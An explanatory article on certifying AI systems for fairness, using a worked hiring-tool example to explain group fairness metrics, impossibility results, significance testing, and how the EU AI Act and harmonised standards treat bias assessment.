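# Certifying the fairness of AI systems: statistical tests, thresholds, documentation and monitoring

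## What does it mean to certify an AI system as fair?

A fairness certificate is an assessor's written statement that an AI system keeps differences in how it treats groups, such as men and women, within a declared limit. These systems make decisions about people or inform those decisions, for example by ranking job applicants, pricing insurance policies, or estimating how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Laboratories have long certified products such as kettles and crash helmets against published requirements, so buyers do not need to repeat the tests. Fairness is harder to certify because reasonable people define it differently, and the same system can pass under one common measure and fail under another.

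The International Organization for Standardization defines the general vocabulary in its standard ISO/IEC 17000 (ISO, 2020). *Conformity assessment* means demonstrating that an object, here an AI system, fulfils specified requirements, which can be any stated needs or expectations, detailed or general. When the *provider*, the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, vouches for its own product, the result is called a declaration. Only an independent body with no interest in using the product can issue a certification. ISO treats an audit by a consultant whom the provider hires and controls as the provider's own. Accreditation is an outside body's confirmation that the certifiers are competent and impartial.

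Most of those who rely on a fairness certificate cannot run the test themselves. A *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system, may buy a hiring tool without ever seeing its code or training data. An applicant sees only the decision about her and has nothing to compare it with. According to ISO, a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, conveys assurance but does not by itself create contractual or legal guarantees, and it covers only the objects and characteristics within its declared scope. The issuer can suspend or withdraw it if the product stops meeting the requirements.

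### Certifying a system and certifying an organisation

A company can hold an AI certificate even if nobody outside it has tested any of its systems for fairness. The best-known AI standard open to certification, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for a management system: the policies, objectives and procedures by which an organisation governs its use of AI. ISO (2023) explains that the standard is for managing risks across an organisation rather than examining the details of specific AI applications. An auditor who certifies a firm against it may confirm that the firm has a procedure for checking its hiring tool for bias, but this does not establish what share of women the tool selects.

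*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, notes that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the EU AI Act concerns risks to individuals. The Act requires conformity assessment of high-risk AI systems before sale. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards, the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, so the Commission has requested a new standard.

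Institutions for certifying organisations are further along than those for certifying AI systems. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) weighs certifying the professionals who assess AI, certifying their procedures, and accrediting their firms, but puts the certification of AI products outside its scope. It found the quality of existing certificates of competence in AI assurance hard to judge, and none came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body. UKAS has since been developing accreditation for bodies that certify organisations' AI management systems under ISO/IEC 42001.

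### One hiring tool, several answers

Certifying the system itself means measuring its decisions. For example, suppose a hiring tool screens 1,000 men and 1,000 women for interviews. It selects 500 men, including 450 of the 600 who are qualified for the job. It selects 460 women, including 400 of the 500 who are qualified. We can calculate four standard measures from these counts.

| Measure | How to compute it | Men | Women |
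|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | selected ÷ all applicants | 50% | 46% |
| True positive rate | qualified and selected ÷ all qualified | 75% | 80% |
| False positive rate | unqualified but selected ÷ all unqualified | 12.5% | 12% |
| Precision | qualified and selected ÷ all selected | 90% | 87% |

The *gap* in selection rates is 4 percentage points in men's favor. The *impact ratio*, which divides a group's selection rate by the highest rate of any group, is 46 ÷ 50, or 0.92.

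Among qualified applicants, women have the higher selection rate, at 80% compared with 75% for men. The *false negative rate*, the share of qualified applicants the tool wrongly rejects, is 100% minus the true positive rate, so it is 20% for women and 25% for men. Women still have the lower selection rate overall because their *base rate*, the share of applicants who are qualified, is 50%, compared with 60% for men.

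It is harder to say which group the difference in precision favors. One in ten selected men is unqualified, compared with about one in eight selected women. An employer who noticed this difference might start to discount the tool's recommendations of women, while a rejected man might cite the same difference to complain that the tool demanded more of men.

Each measure has a matching idea of fairness. *Statistical parity*, also known as demographic parity, requires equal selection rates. *Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates, and *equalized odds* adds equal false positive rates. *Predictive parity* requires equal precision. *Calibration* applies to scores rather than yes-or-no decisions. For example, if the tool gives a group of applicants a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70% of the men and about 70% of the women in that group should turn out to be qualified. The measures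 also require different data. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) points out that equalized odds depends on reliable ground truth, meaning a trustworthy record of who was qualified, which is often unavailable. Selection rates require only a list of decisions and each applicant's group.

All of these compare groups. *Individual fairness* instead requires that two applicants who are alike in everything relevant to the job receive the same treatment, so somebody has to decide what is relevant.

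### Why the measures cannot all be equal

In general, no tool can satisfy every group measure of fairness at once. This became widely known through a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, reporters at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received a high-risk label nearly twice as often as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the label meant the same thing in both groups, since about the same share of high-risk defendants in each group went on to reoffend.

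The two findings are compatible, as Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed with the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County. Reoffending rates in those data were 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. Precision (PPV, for positive predictive value), the two error rates (FPR and FNR) and the base rate *p* obey an identity:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR})$$

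This equation follows from the definitions of the rates and holds for any set of decisions that includes some correct selections. In the hiring example, it gives a false positive rate of 1.5 × 0.111 × 0.75 = 12.5% for the men and 1 × 0.15 × 0.80 = 12% for the women. If two groups have the same precision and the same false negative rate but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ.

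The identity limits what adjusting the hiring tool can achieve. If the provider gives women the same precision (90%) and true positive rate (75%) as men, the tool selects 375 qualified women and about 42 unqualified ones. The false positive rate for women drops to 8.3%, compared with 12.5% for men, and women's selection rate drops to under 42%. If the provider instead equalises both error rates, precision is about 86% for women and 90% for men.

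*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved the corresponding result for scores. Its three conditions are calibration within each group, the same average score for the truly positive members of both groups (here, the qualified), and the same average score for the truly negative members. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the score predicts perfectly. So when one group contains a larger share of qualified people than another and prediction is imperfect, a score that means the same thing for both groups will have different error rates for each. The proof does not depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies to human interviewers as much as to software.

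The theorem concerns exact equality, which hardly any assessor would demand. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that if the measures may differ by a small tolerance, there are large sets of models with nearly equal precision, false positive rates and false negative rates despite moderate differences in base rates. Their experiments on five real datasets confirmed this. The hiring tool is another example, since its base rates differ by ten points but none of the four gaps in the table exceeds five. Kleinberg and colleagues' approximate version of their theorem is consistent with these results. It shows that as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. How much the impossibility matters to a certifier therefore depends on how far apart the base rates are and how much difference the certificate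 allows.

A second way around the theorem is to let the base rates change. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) assumes that people respond to the decision rule, as students might study harder for a test that rewards study, and constructs rules that achieve both equal error rates and equal precision. Chouldechova's identity still applies, so unless prediction is perfect, such a rule must make the base rates equal. This may interest someone designing a policy, but it is little help to an assessor evaluating a finished tool with data on last year's applicants.

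### Fair in a stated sense

If no tool can be fair by every measure, a certificate that calls a tool "fair" is incomplete unless it says in what sense. The Austrian research centre Know Center based a certification proposal on this point in a white paper written while the EU AI Act was still a draft. The paper opens with an example in which ten women and fifty men apply for a job. Choosing ten of each gives equal numbers, but every woman is accepted and four in five men are rejected. Choosing two women and ten men gives equal rates, but it may also look wrong if the two groups have very different educational backgrounds. Notions of fairness also vary between countries and change over time. A certifier should therefore report that an application is "fair in the following sense", with a readable account of the definition and the setting, and never just that "this application is fair".

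The proposal starts with the developer, because there is no general fairness requirement to test against. The developer has to identify the groups at risk, the region and legal context of use, possible indirect and long-term effects, and how fair the decisions were before the system existed. It then has to choose and justify a definition of fairness. The certifier reviews that choice and checks whether the developer has left out any harmful issue. It then computes the measures, examines the application (including the code, if available), and writes a report on the definitions used and how the application met them.

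The weak point is the choice of definition. A provider of the hiring tool that expected criticism on behalf of women could declare equal opportunity as its standard, under which women come out five points ahead. The certifier can object, but the white paper gives no rule for when an objection should prevail. Some arguments tie the measure to the use. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, links equal false positive rates to detention decisions, where a false positive is a person held who would not have offended, and calibration to clinical scores that a physician has to interpret. Without such a rule, certifying a system as "fair in the following sense" discloses what the assessor tested but does not ensure that the assessor tested the right thing.

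A certificate of fairness must specify the criteria tested, however many there are. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that a system can satisfy any finite checklist of group criteria while the groups still differ on some further criterion, because no finite list captures every way in which two populations can differ. The standard is strict, since any difference between the groups' data counts as a potential source of unfairness, and the criterion that fails may be one that nobody has a moral reason to care about, such as the average length of a CV. But the theorem still rules out an unqualified certificate of fairness, even for groups with equal base rates.

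Actual certificates do not always specify which sense of "fair" they use. Know Center now awards its own seal, and its *TrustworthyAI Assessment Guideline 2026* (2026) groups fairness with transparency and explainability under one of seven headings. The published criterion asks for a sound understanding of bias and fairness in the data and the application, but it does not specify a measure or a permissible gap, or require the seal's holder to publish a definition. The centre does its assessment during research or prototyping. The holder then monitors itself under a plan that it submits, and the seal is valid for 24 months unless the centre revokes it. The seal's published terms are vaguer than those the centre's own white paper recommended.

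India has instead moved towards a single number. *Nishpaksh* (Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal, 2026) describes software that implements a fairness standard from the country's Telecommunication Engineering Centre, for use in self-certification or third-party audits. The assessor fills in a questionnaire on bias risks, selects measures and thresholds suited to the sector, and runs the tests. The software then reduces the results to a Fairness Score and a Bias Index, which measures how far the system's results lie from those of a reference model presumed to be fair. The outcome therefore depends on the choice of reference. In the demonstration, on COMPAS data, the "fair" baseline has a larger selection-rate difference (0.187) than the model that the researchers deliberately exposed to racial bias (0.106). A system could earn a good score by resembling a poor reference, and a reader who saw only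 the score could not tell.

### What a sample can show

Even with an agreed measure, an assessor sees only a sample. The 2,000 applicants represent all the people whom the hiring tool will judge, and another 2,000 would have produced slightly different rates. A certificate concerns the *true gap*, which is the gap that would appear across an unlimited number of similar applicants. Statisticians use a few basic concepts to draw conclusions about the true gap from the sample.

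A *null hypothesis* is the claim that a test assumes is true unless there is strong enough evidence against it. Usually the claim is that the true gap is zero, so that men and women have the same underlying chance of selection. The *p-value* is the probability of seeing a result at least as far from the null hypothesis as the actual one, if the null hypothesis were true. With 1,000 people in each group, chance alone typically moves the difference in selection rates by about 2.2 points in either direction. A gap of 4 points is 1.79 times that, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 7% of the time, so the p-value is 0.07. This is not the probability that the tool is fair, because the calculation assumes equal treatment.

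The *significance level* is the cut-off for the p-value, which the assessor should fix before looking at the data. By convention it is often 5%, so the test will reject a true null hypothesis in one case out of twenty. The p-value for the hiring tool's gap is 0.07, so the gap is not significant at the 5% level and the test does not reject the hypothesis of equal treatment.

That does not show that treatment is equal. A *confidence interval* shows why by giving the range of true gaps that are reasonably compatible with the data. For the hiring tool, the 95% interval runs from about −0.4 to 8.4 points, so the data fit both a tool that treats the sexes alike and one that puts women more than eight points behind. The 95% describes the method, which would produce intervals containing the true gap in 95% of repeated samples. Assessors can compute the interval with a formula or, as the Indian software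 does, by *bootstrapping*, drawing many random samples from the existing data and measuring how much the result varies.

*Power* is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when it is false. If the true gap were 4 points, a test at the 5% level with 1,000 men and 1,000 women would detect it only about 43% of the time. Larger samples raise the power. With 10,000 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the p-value would fall below one in ten million, although the tool would be no less fair.

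### Statistical bias and unlawful discrimination

In statistics, *bias* is systematic error, meaning that an estimate tends to miss the true value in the same direction. Writers on AI also use the word for any systematic difference between groups in outcomes or errors. Measuring either kind of bias depends on good records. Every measure in the hiring example except the selection rate depends on who was recorded as "qualified". If those records come from managers who underrated women, the true positive rate of 80% covers only the people the managers rated as qualified, which may leave out qualified women. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites a study of this kind of problem by Sariola and colleagues, who resampled hiring data until the groups had equal base rates. The usual measures then appeared to show parity. Data from audit studies, in which researchers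 typically send employers matched applications that differ only in one trait, such as apparent ethnicity, still showed a disparity of about 10%.

Discrimination is a legal category, and a measured difference between groups is at most evidence of it. *Fairness of AI Systems in the Legal Context*, by Paternolli, Dalla Preda and Giacobazzi, describes two main forms of discrimination in EU law. Direct discrimination is less favourable treatment of a person because of a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, and it is lawful if the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The gap in the hiring example, between selection rates of 50% and 46%, could therefore be lawful if it came from a test of skills that the job requires, and unlawful if it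 came from favouring candidates without career breaks and the employer could not justify doing so.

Equal numbers for men and women do not rule out discrimination either. A provider could close the gap by deducting points from every male applicant, but this would treat individual men less favourably because of their sex, which is direct discrimination unless a rule on positive action permits it. Direct and indirect discrimination can be hard to tell apart even in simple cases. Paternolli and colleagues' example of direct discrimination is an airport face-recognition system that is less accurate for people of African descent and so leads to more checks on them. Their example of indirect discrimination is an office entry system with higher error rates for women and for people who are not white. Both examples involve the same kind of error statistics, so an assessor who had only those statistics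 could not tell which form of discrimination was at issue, or whether a justification existed. Paternolli and colleagues also observe that the EU AI Act refers to fairness without specifically defining it, which leaves a provider to work out from the Act's other duties what evidence about bias it has to produce.

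## What does the EU AI Act require a provider to show about bias?

The EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to examine its data for bias, act on what it finds and document the work. The Act sets no limit on how large a difference between groups may be. For a hiring tool like the one in the running example, the provider assesses its own compliance, and no outside body has to approve the result before the tool goes on sale.

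Whether a system counts as high-risk depends on its use. Annex III of the Act lists sensitive uses, including recruitment (such as filtering job applications), education, credit scoring, and the pricing of life and health insurance. The Act exempts some Annex III systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but never one that profiles people, as a tool that scores job applicants normally does. AI is also high-risk if it serves as a safety component in a product that needs third-party assessment under the EU product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices and lifts.

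### The duties on data, risk and accuracy

The main provision on bias is Article 10, on data governance. A provider that trains a model must examine its training, validation and testing data for possible biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. It must then take "appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate" the biases it has identified. It must also identify any gaps in the data that prevent compliance.

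The data must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must suit the groups of people on whom deployers will use the system. These requirements would rule out training the hiring tool on men's applications alone. But the Act sets no number for "sufficiently", so it leaves open whether a data set with 20% women is enough when half of all applicants are women.

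Article 10 covers data, but the 4-point gap in selection rates is in the tool's decisions. A provider could find nothing wrong with its records and still build a tool that selects fewer women. Article 9, on risk management, covers the decisions. It requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. The provider must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose, which is the closest the Act comes to prescribing a statistical test.

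Fixing the thresholds in advance stops a provider from computing every measure and reporting the most flattering one, but the provider still chooses the measures and thresholds. The hiring tool would pass if its provider allowed true positive rates to differ by up to 10 points, since they differ by 5, and would fail if the provider required an impact ratio of at least 0.95, since its ratio is 0.92. An authority could object that a measure does not suit recruitment, but the Act does not name a preferred one.

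Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and obliges the provider to declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Accuracy ordinarily means the share of decisions that were correct. The hiring tool is correct for 800 of the 1,000 men (450 qualified and selected, 350 unqualified and rejected) and 840 of the 1,000 women, so its overall accuracy is 82%. A provider could truthfully declare that figure without revealing that the tool selects women less often or makes more mistakes about men. Article 13, which covers the instructions for use, requires performance figures for specific groups only "when appropriate".

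Article 15 also requires the provider of a system that keeps learning after sale to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later decisions. This could happen if the hiring tool retrained on its own past selections, because it would have no data on how the applicants it wrongly rejected would have performed in the job.

None of these articles contains a named fairness measure, a maximum gap, a hypothesis test or a confidence level. Instead, they rely on the words "appropriate", "sufficiently" and "likely". One argument for this drafting is that the Act covers exam proctoring and border control as well as hiring, and a single number would suit few of these uses. But a provider cannot tell from the Act whether a 4-point gap is acceptable.

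### Who carries out the assessment

Article 43 of the Act assigns each kind of system to an assessment procedure. Providers of Annex III systems outside biometrics follow *internal control*. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation (Annex IV lists the contents) to judge whether the system complies, and checks that its design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. This procedure does not involve a *notified body*, which is an independent organisation that a state has designated to assess products under EU law.

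| System | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, education, essential services, critical infrastructure, law enforcement, migration, justice (Annex III, points 2–8) | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometrics (Annex III, point 1), if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
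| Biometrics, in other cases | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the product's own legislation requires | 2 August 2028 |

Biometric systems include those for remote identification, emotion recognition and sorting people into categories by their physical traits. Their providers have a reason to want finished standards, because a provider that has no standard to apply, or applies only part of one, must go to a notified body for assessment. If the standards do not arrive, the Commission can write *common specifications* as a substitute. The assessment route for a hiring tool is the same whether or not its provider follows any standard.

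A company that builds recruitment software can therefore choose the fairness measure, set the threshold, run the test and decide whether the software has passed. The Commission may extend notified-body assessment to hiring and the other uses in points 2–8 of Annex III. It must first consider how well internal control protects fundamental rights and whether notified bodies have the capacity. At the moment they would also lack the right designation, because the official list of codes that defines what a notified body may assess covers only biometrics among the Annex III uses. The Commission can add to that list.

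Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an *EU declaration of conformity*, taking responsibility for compliance, and must keep it for ten years. In ISO's vocabulary this is a declaration by the provider, not a certification. The provider then puts the CE mark on the system, or displays it digitally, and in most Annex III cases registers the system in an EU database. A buyer who sees the CE mark on a hiring tool learns that the provider believes the tool complies, but not whether anyone else has compared the selection rates of men and women.

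Once a system is on sale, national market surveillance authorities can investigate it, and public bodies that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain the provider's documentation through those authorities. The provider must repeat the assessment after a *substantial modification*, but changes to a self-learning system do not count as one if the provider planned and documented them at the start.

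### When the duties apply

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III were due to start on 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted on 8 July 2026 and published in the Official Journal on 24 July, delayed the start to 2 December 2027 for these systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in Annex I products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. The new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are unfinished.

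The postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which contain the classification rules, the requirements and the obligations of providers. It does not cover Section 5, which contains Article 43 and the rules on the declaration and the CE mark. The procedures in Section 5 have formally applied since August 2026, but the requirements that a provider would assess a system against are not yet binding.

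Under a transitional rule, a system lawfully put on the market before the relevant date becomes subject to the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly. According to the preamble, once a single unit has been sold, this exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A company that first sells its hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore keep selling the unchanged tool for years without carrying out the examination required by Article 10. For software, the length of the exemption will depend on whether retraining a model counts as a significant design change, which the regulation does not settle. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

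The amendments kept the 2024 wording of the core duty to examine data for possible biases and mitigate them. They moved the permission to use sensitive personal data for bias detection from Article 10(5) to a new Article 4a, which is already in force and also covers deployers and providers of other AI systems. For AI in Annex I products, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where existing product law gives equal protection. In those cases, it may limit the requirements of Articles 9 to 15, including the one on bias.

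### The standards that are to supply the detail

The EU usually writes broad requirements into product law and leaves the engineering detail to *harmonised standards*. The Commission requests these from CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, whose joint committee JTC 21 handles AI. Following such a standard is voluntary, but a provider that does so gets a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities presume its system meets the requirements the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise. The presumption begins only once the Commission cites the published standard in the Official Journal.

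A standard could specify what "examination in view of possible biases" must include. For example, it might require the provider of the hiring tool to report selection rates by sex, with 95% confidence intervals, based on at least a stated number of applicants. The provider would then know what to compute, and an authority would know what to look for in the file.

The document most likely to do this is the draft European standard prEN 18283, *Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*. DIN (2026), the German standards body, lists an English draft dated November 2026. The draft covers how to assess and treat bias, both in data and from algorithm design. This includes bias that the provider and the deployer do not want, judged by how they have specified the system.

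If that wording means the provider's specification determines which bias is unwanted, a provider that specified equal true positive rates might treat the gap in selection rates as outside its concern. But the scope uses the word "includes", so it may cover more. The Act's own duty also covers any bias likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, whatever the provider wants. A standard cannot narrow that duty, but it could leave part of it without a presumption of conformity.

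Three other standards bear on bias less directly:

- *Datasets.* CEN-CENELEC's *Quality and governance of datasets in AI*, or prEN 18284, defines metrics and methods for judging whether data are representative, relevant, complete and correct. It could therefore say how a provider shows that its data are "sufficiently representative". It is still listed as a draft.
- *Risk management.* CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), or prEN 18228, corresponds to Article 9. The committee finished a version in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026), a bulletin from the European trade union confederation, reported. The draft for comment is dated May 2026, and DIN held its public enquiry from 11 September to 11 November.
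- *Quality management.* CEN-CENELEC's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) is the furthest along and has lost its draft prefix, as EN 18286:2026. Like ISO/IEC 42001, it sets requirements for the provider's organisation and not for the decisions of a particular tool.

The published scopes of these four documents contain no numerical limit on disparity, required test or confidence level. This is weak evidence about the clauses themselves, because a scope describes a standard's subject and would not normally include its thresholds. The word "measures" in the title of prEN 18283 could equally refer to a fixed list of metrics or a set from which the provider chooses. Until the text is final, providers have no official number to design for.

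In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC set up a small group of already active experts to complete six of the most delayed drafts, aiming to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026, according to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). The bias standard was still a draft in November 2026, with comments and revisions to come, so it will almost certainly miss that target. The Act's postponement leaves about a year to finish the standard before the duties apply to hiring tools.

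Two international documents on bias are available now. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (ISO/IEC TR 24027, 2021) describes sources of bias and ways to measure it, including equalized odds, equal opportunity and demographic parity. It is a technical report, so it imposes no requirements. *Treatment of unwanted bias* (ISO/IEC TS 12791, 2024) is a technical specification for organisations of any type and size. It covers ways to reduce bias, over a system's life, in machine learning that sorts cases into categories or predicts numbers.

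CEN and CENELEC have adopted both documents in Europe, but neither gives a presumption of conformity. The Estonian standards body's entry for the European edition of TR 24027 lists no associated EU law. A provider can use the report to find and define candidate measures, and the specification to choose a remedy, but it still has to decide which measure should govern the hiring tool.

### Should standards bodies decide what counts as fair?

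Many lawyers doubt that a private committee should decide whether women may have a selection rate four points below men's. That is a question about what people owe one another, unlike the force of a crash-helmet test, which engineers can sensibly set. Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, describe a dilemma that commentators have raised. CEN and CENELEC arguably lack the legitimacy to settle such questions on their own, but if they seek agreement among groups with conflicting interests, they may never reach it, because the methods for detecting and mitigating bias are themselves unsettled. In a draft decision of January 2025, the Commission acknowledged that it is difficult to put fundamental rights into technical standards.

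Defenders of the system point out that many people can intervene before a standard takes effect. During the public enquiry, any stakeholder in a member country can comment on the draft, even without belonging to the national standards body, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) explains. Before the enquiry opens, the Commission also reviews the drafts it has requested. Experts who know how fairness metrics behave are less likely than legislators to demand combinations that the impossibility results generally rule out, such as equal precision and equal error rates.

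After a harmonised standard is published, a member state or the European Parliament can still object to it under the EU's general law on standardisation, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation. The Court of Justice held in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that it can interpret them. Compliance with a standard would not defeat a discrimination claim, because the presumption of conformity concerns the requirements of the AI Act. A rejected applicant could still sue under equality law, and the employer would have to justify the disadvantage.

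The consensus part of this defence has become harder to maintain since the October 2025 decision. Besides the small drafting group, the standards bodies agreed that a draft can be published after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual formal vote, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025) reported. In that case, national bodies don't vote on changes made after the enquiry comments. The law firm CMS notes that the fast-tracked work includes the drafts on datasets and bias. Critics quoted there say the shortcuts weaken the "core principle of consensus", and some of the drafters expect serious harm to standardisation. CEN and CENELEC call the measures exceptional and temporary and have kept the public enquiry.

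It is also unclear who is responsible for the resulting standard. In reply to a complaint, the Commission said it was not responsible for the standardisation process or its outcomes. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints of maladministration by EU institutions, wrote that this seemed hard to reconcile with recent case law, and asked the Commission to explain its position and hand over documents. If the Commission disclaims responsibility for a standard that it requests, reviews and cites, the standard's legitimacy has to rest on the committee.

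Later legal review is a safeguard, but it is slow and depends on somebody noticing a problem, which is hard for applicants who see only their own result. By the time a court rules, thousands of systems could have met a lenient threshold and gained a presumption of conformity.

The objection is much weaker against some parts of a bias standard than others. Experts can agree on how to calculate a confidence interval or report missing data on sex, but their expertise does not determine whether the permitted gap should be 2 points or 10. A standard that fixed the methods and required providers to publish their chosen measure and margin would stay mostly within the committee's competence, though it would leave the provider of the hiring tool to make the most contested choice alone. If the EU wants a common limit, the Commission could set one in common specifications and would at least be answerable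 for it.

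## Which measure of fairness, and which groups, should the certificate name?

The choice of measure depends first on what records exist. Most measures other than selection rates require an *outcome label*, a record of what the tool was trying to predict, such as whether an applicant was qualified. In hiring, that record is usually missing for the people the tool rejected, because nobody saw them do the job.

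### What each measure presupposes

| Measure | Data needed | Must the outcome label be reliable? | A use it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | Decisions and groups | No label needed | First sift of job applications |
| Equal true positive rates | Also who was qualified, including among the rejected | Yes | Benefit claims, if officials re-examine some refusals |
| Equal true and false positive rates | The same, for qualified and unqualified people | Yes | Identity checks at a border |
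| Calibration | Scores, groups, and outcomes at every score level | Yes | Clinical risk scores |
| Equal selection rates within strata | Decisions, groups and the stratifying factor | No label needed, but the factor must be legitimate | Admission to several courses or jobs at once |

Requiring equal selection rates makes sense if there is no good reason to expect the groups to merit the favourable decision at different rates, or no trustworthy way to find out. This is often the case in a first sift of job applications. But clinicians have no reason to want equal rates of diagnosis for men and women when a disease is more common in one sex, as Grazioso, Naccarella and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment*.

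Requiring equal true positive rates protects qualified people in one group from being rejected more often than those in another, but the assessor has to know who was qualified, including among the 540 women the tool rejected. An assessor could ask experts to grade a random sample of applications with the names removed, though the grades would be only as good as the experts' judgment. Checking for equal error rates requires the same information. Border identity checks are an easier case for this measure, because officers can establish afterwards who a traveller was, and wrong rejections and wrong acceptances both matter.

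Calibration suits scores that a person has to interpret, such as clinical scores, but it is weak protection on its own. Half of the women in the hiring example are qualified, so a tool that gave every woman a score of 50% would be perfectly calibrated for women. An employer with a cut-off of 60% would reject all of them.

### Comparing like with like

A stratified measure compares selection rates among people who share some relevant characteristic, such as the job they applied for. Suppose the 2,000 applicants in the running example applied for two different jobs:

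| Job | Men selected | Women selected |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 360 of 600 (60%) | 244 of 400 (61%) |
| Communications | 140 of 400 (35%) | 216 of 600 (36%) |
| Both jobs | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 460 of 1,000 (46%) |

Women are one point ahead in each job but four points behind overall, because more of them applied for the job that was harder to get. Each job had 1,000 applicants, so an average weighted by each job's total applicants gives adjusted rates of 47.5% for men and 48.5% for women.

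The best-known real case is graduate admission to the University of California, Berkeley, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020) re-examine in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*. Berkeley accepted 44% of 8,442 male applicants and 35% of 4,321 female applicants. Of the six departments with published figures, the most lenient accepted 62% of men and 82% of women, but only 108 women applied to it. The strictest accepted 6% of men and 7% of women. After weighting departments by number of applicants, women made up 42% of those admitted and 40% of those rejected, a small difference in their favour. Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and CEN-CENELEC's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24027:2023* (2023), the European edition of the technical report on AI bias, lists it among the sources of data bias.

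Two jobs are easy to separate, but the strata would soon become tiny if an employer also wanted to account for years of experience, qualifications and test results. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a method for rankings that avoids strata. It removes the parts of the ranking and the protected attribute that the job-relevant features can predict, then measures the association between what remains of each. The auditor needs the features, the attribute and the ranking, but not access to the model's internal scoring.

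### When the stratifying factor carries discrimination

Stratifying can also hide the disadvantage that an audit is supposed to find. Suppose 100 of the men and 220 of the women have had a career break, and the tool selects 20% of applicants with a break and 53.3% of those without one, whatever their sex. It then selects 500 men and 460 women, the same totals as before. An assessor who stratified by career break would find no gap in either stratum and report that the tool treats the sexes alike, even though the penalty for career breaks accounts for the whole overall gap.

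Calculation cannot determine whether an audit should stratify by career breaks. Grazioso and colleagues regard the choice of strata as a normative decision that plays the same role as objective justification in discrimination law. According to *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025), whether a justification succeeds depends on all the circumstances of a case and a nuanced test of proportionality. An employer that would have to justify penalising career breaks in court should also have to justify stratifying by them in an audit.

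Even features that seem to measure merit can be suspect. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, sorted the features in a set of US census records into protected proxies, such as an indicator of age over forty, and merit features, including education and weekly hours. Correcting the decisions that the proxies had changed raised the impact ratio substantially, but not to the usual US legal benchmark, because the merit features were correlated with the proxies. Weekly hours are probably one such feature. Wachter and colleagues give the treatment of part-time workers as an example where judges could see without statistics that a rule would affect women more than men.

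The job applied for is a safer factor to stratify by, provided applicants chose it freely. If recruiters steered women towards communications, or the employer advertised the logistics job mainly to men, stratifying by job would remove the effect of that influence from the result. An assessor should therefore report the overall gap next to the stratified one and require a reason for each factor.

### Why EU discrimination law resists a fixed measure

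Wachter and colleagues argue that no fixed metric can capture discrimination under EU law. The EU's equality directives set no numerical threshold, so courts decide case by case who belongs to the disadvantaged group, whom to compare them with, how serious the disadvantage is, and whether the defendant has justified it. A disparity may matter more if it affects a minority or continues a long-standing injustice. Wachter and colleagues call this approach "contextual equality" and consider it an advantage of the law. A developer who fixed a metric and a threshold in software would be making a decision that belongs to judges.

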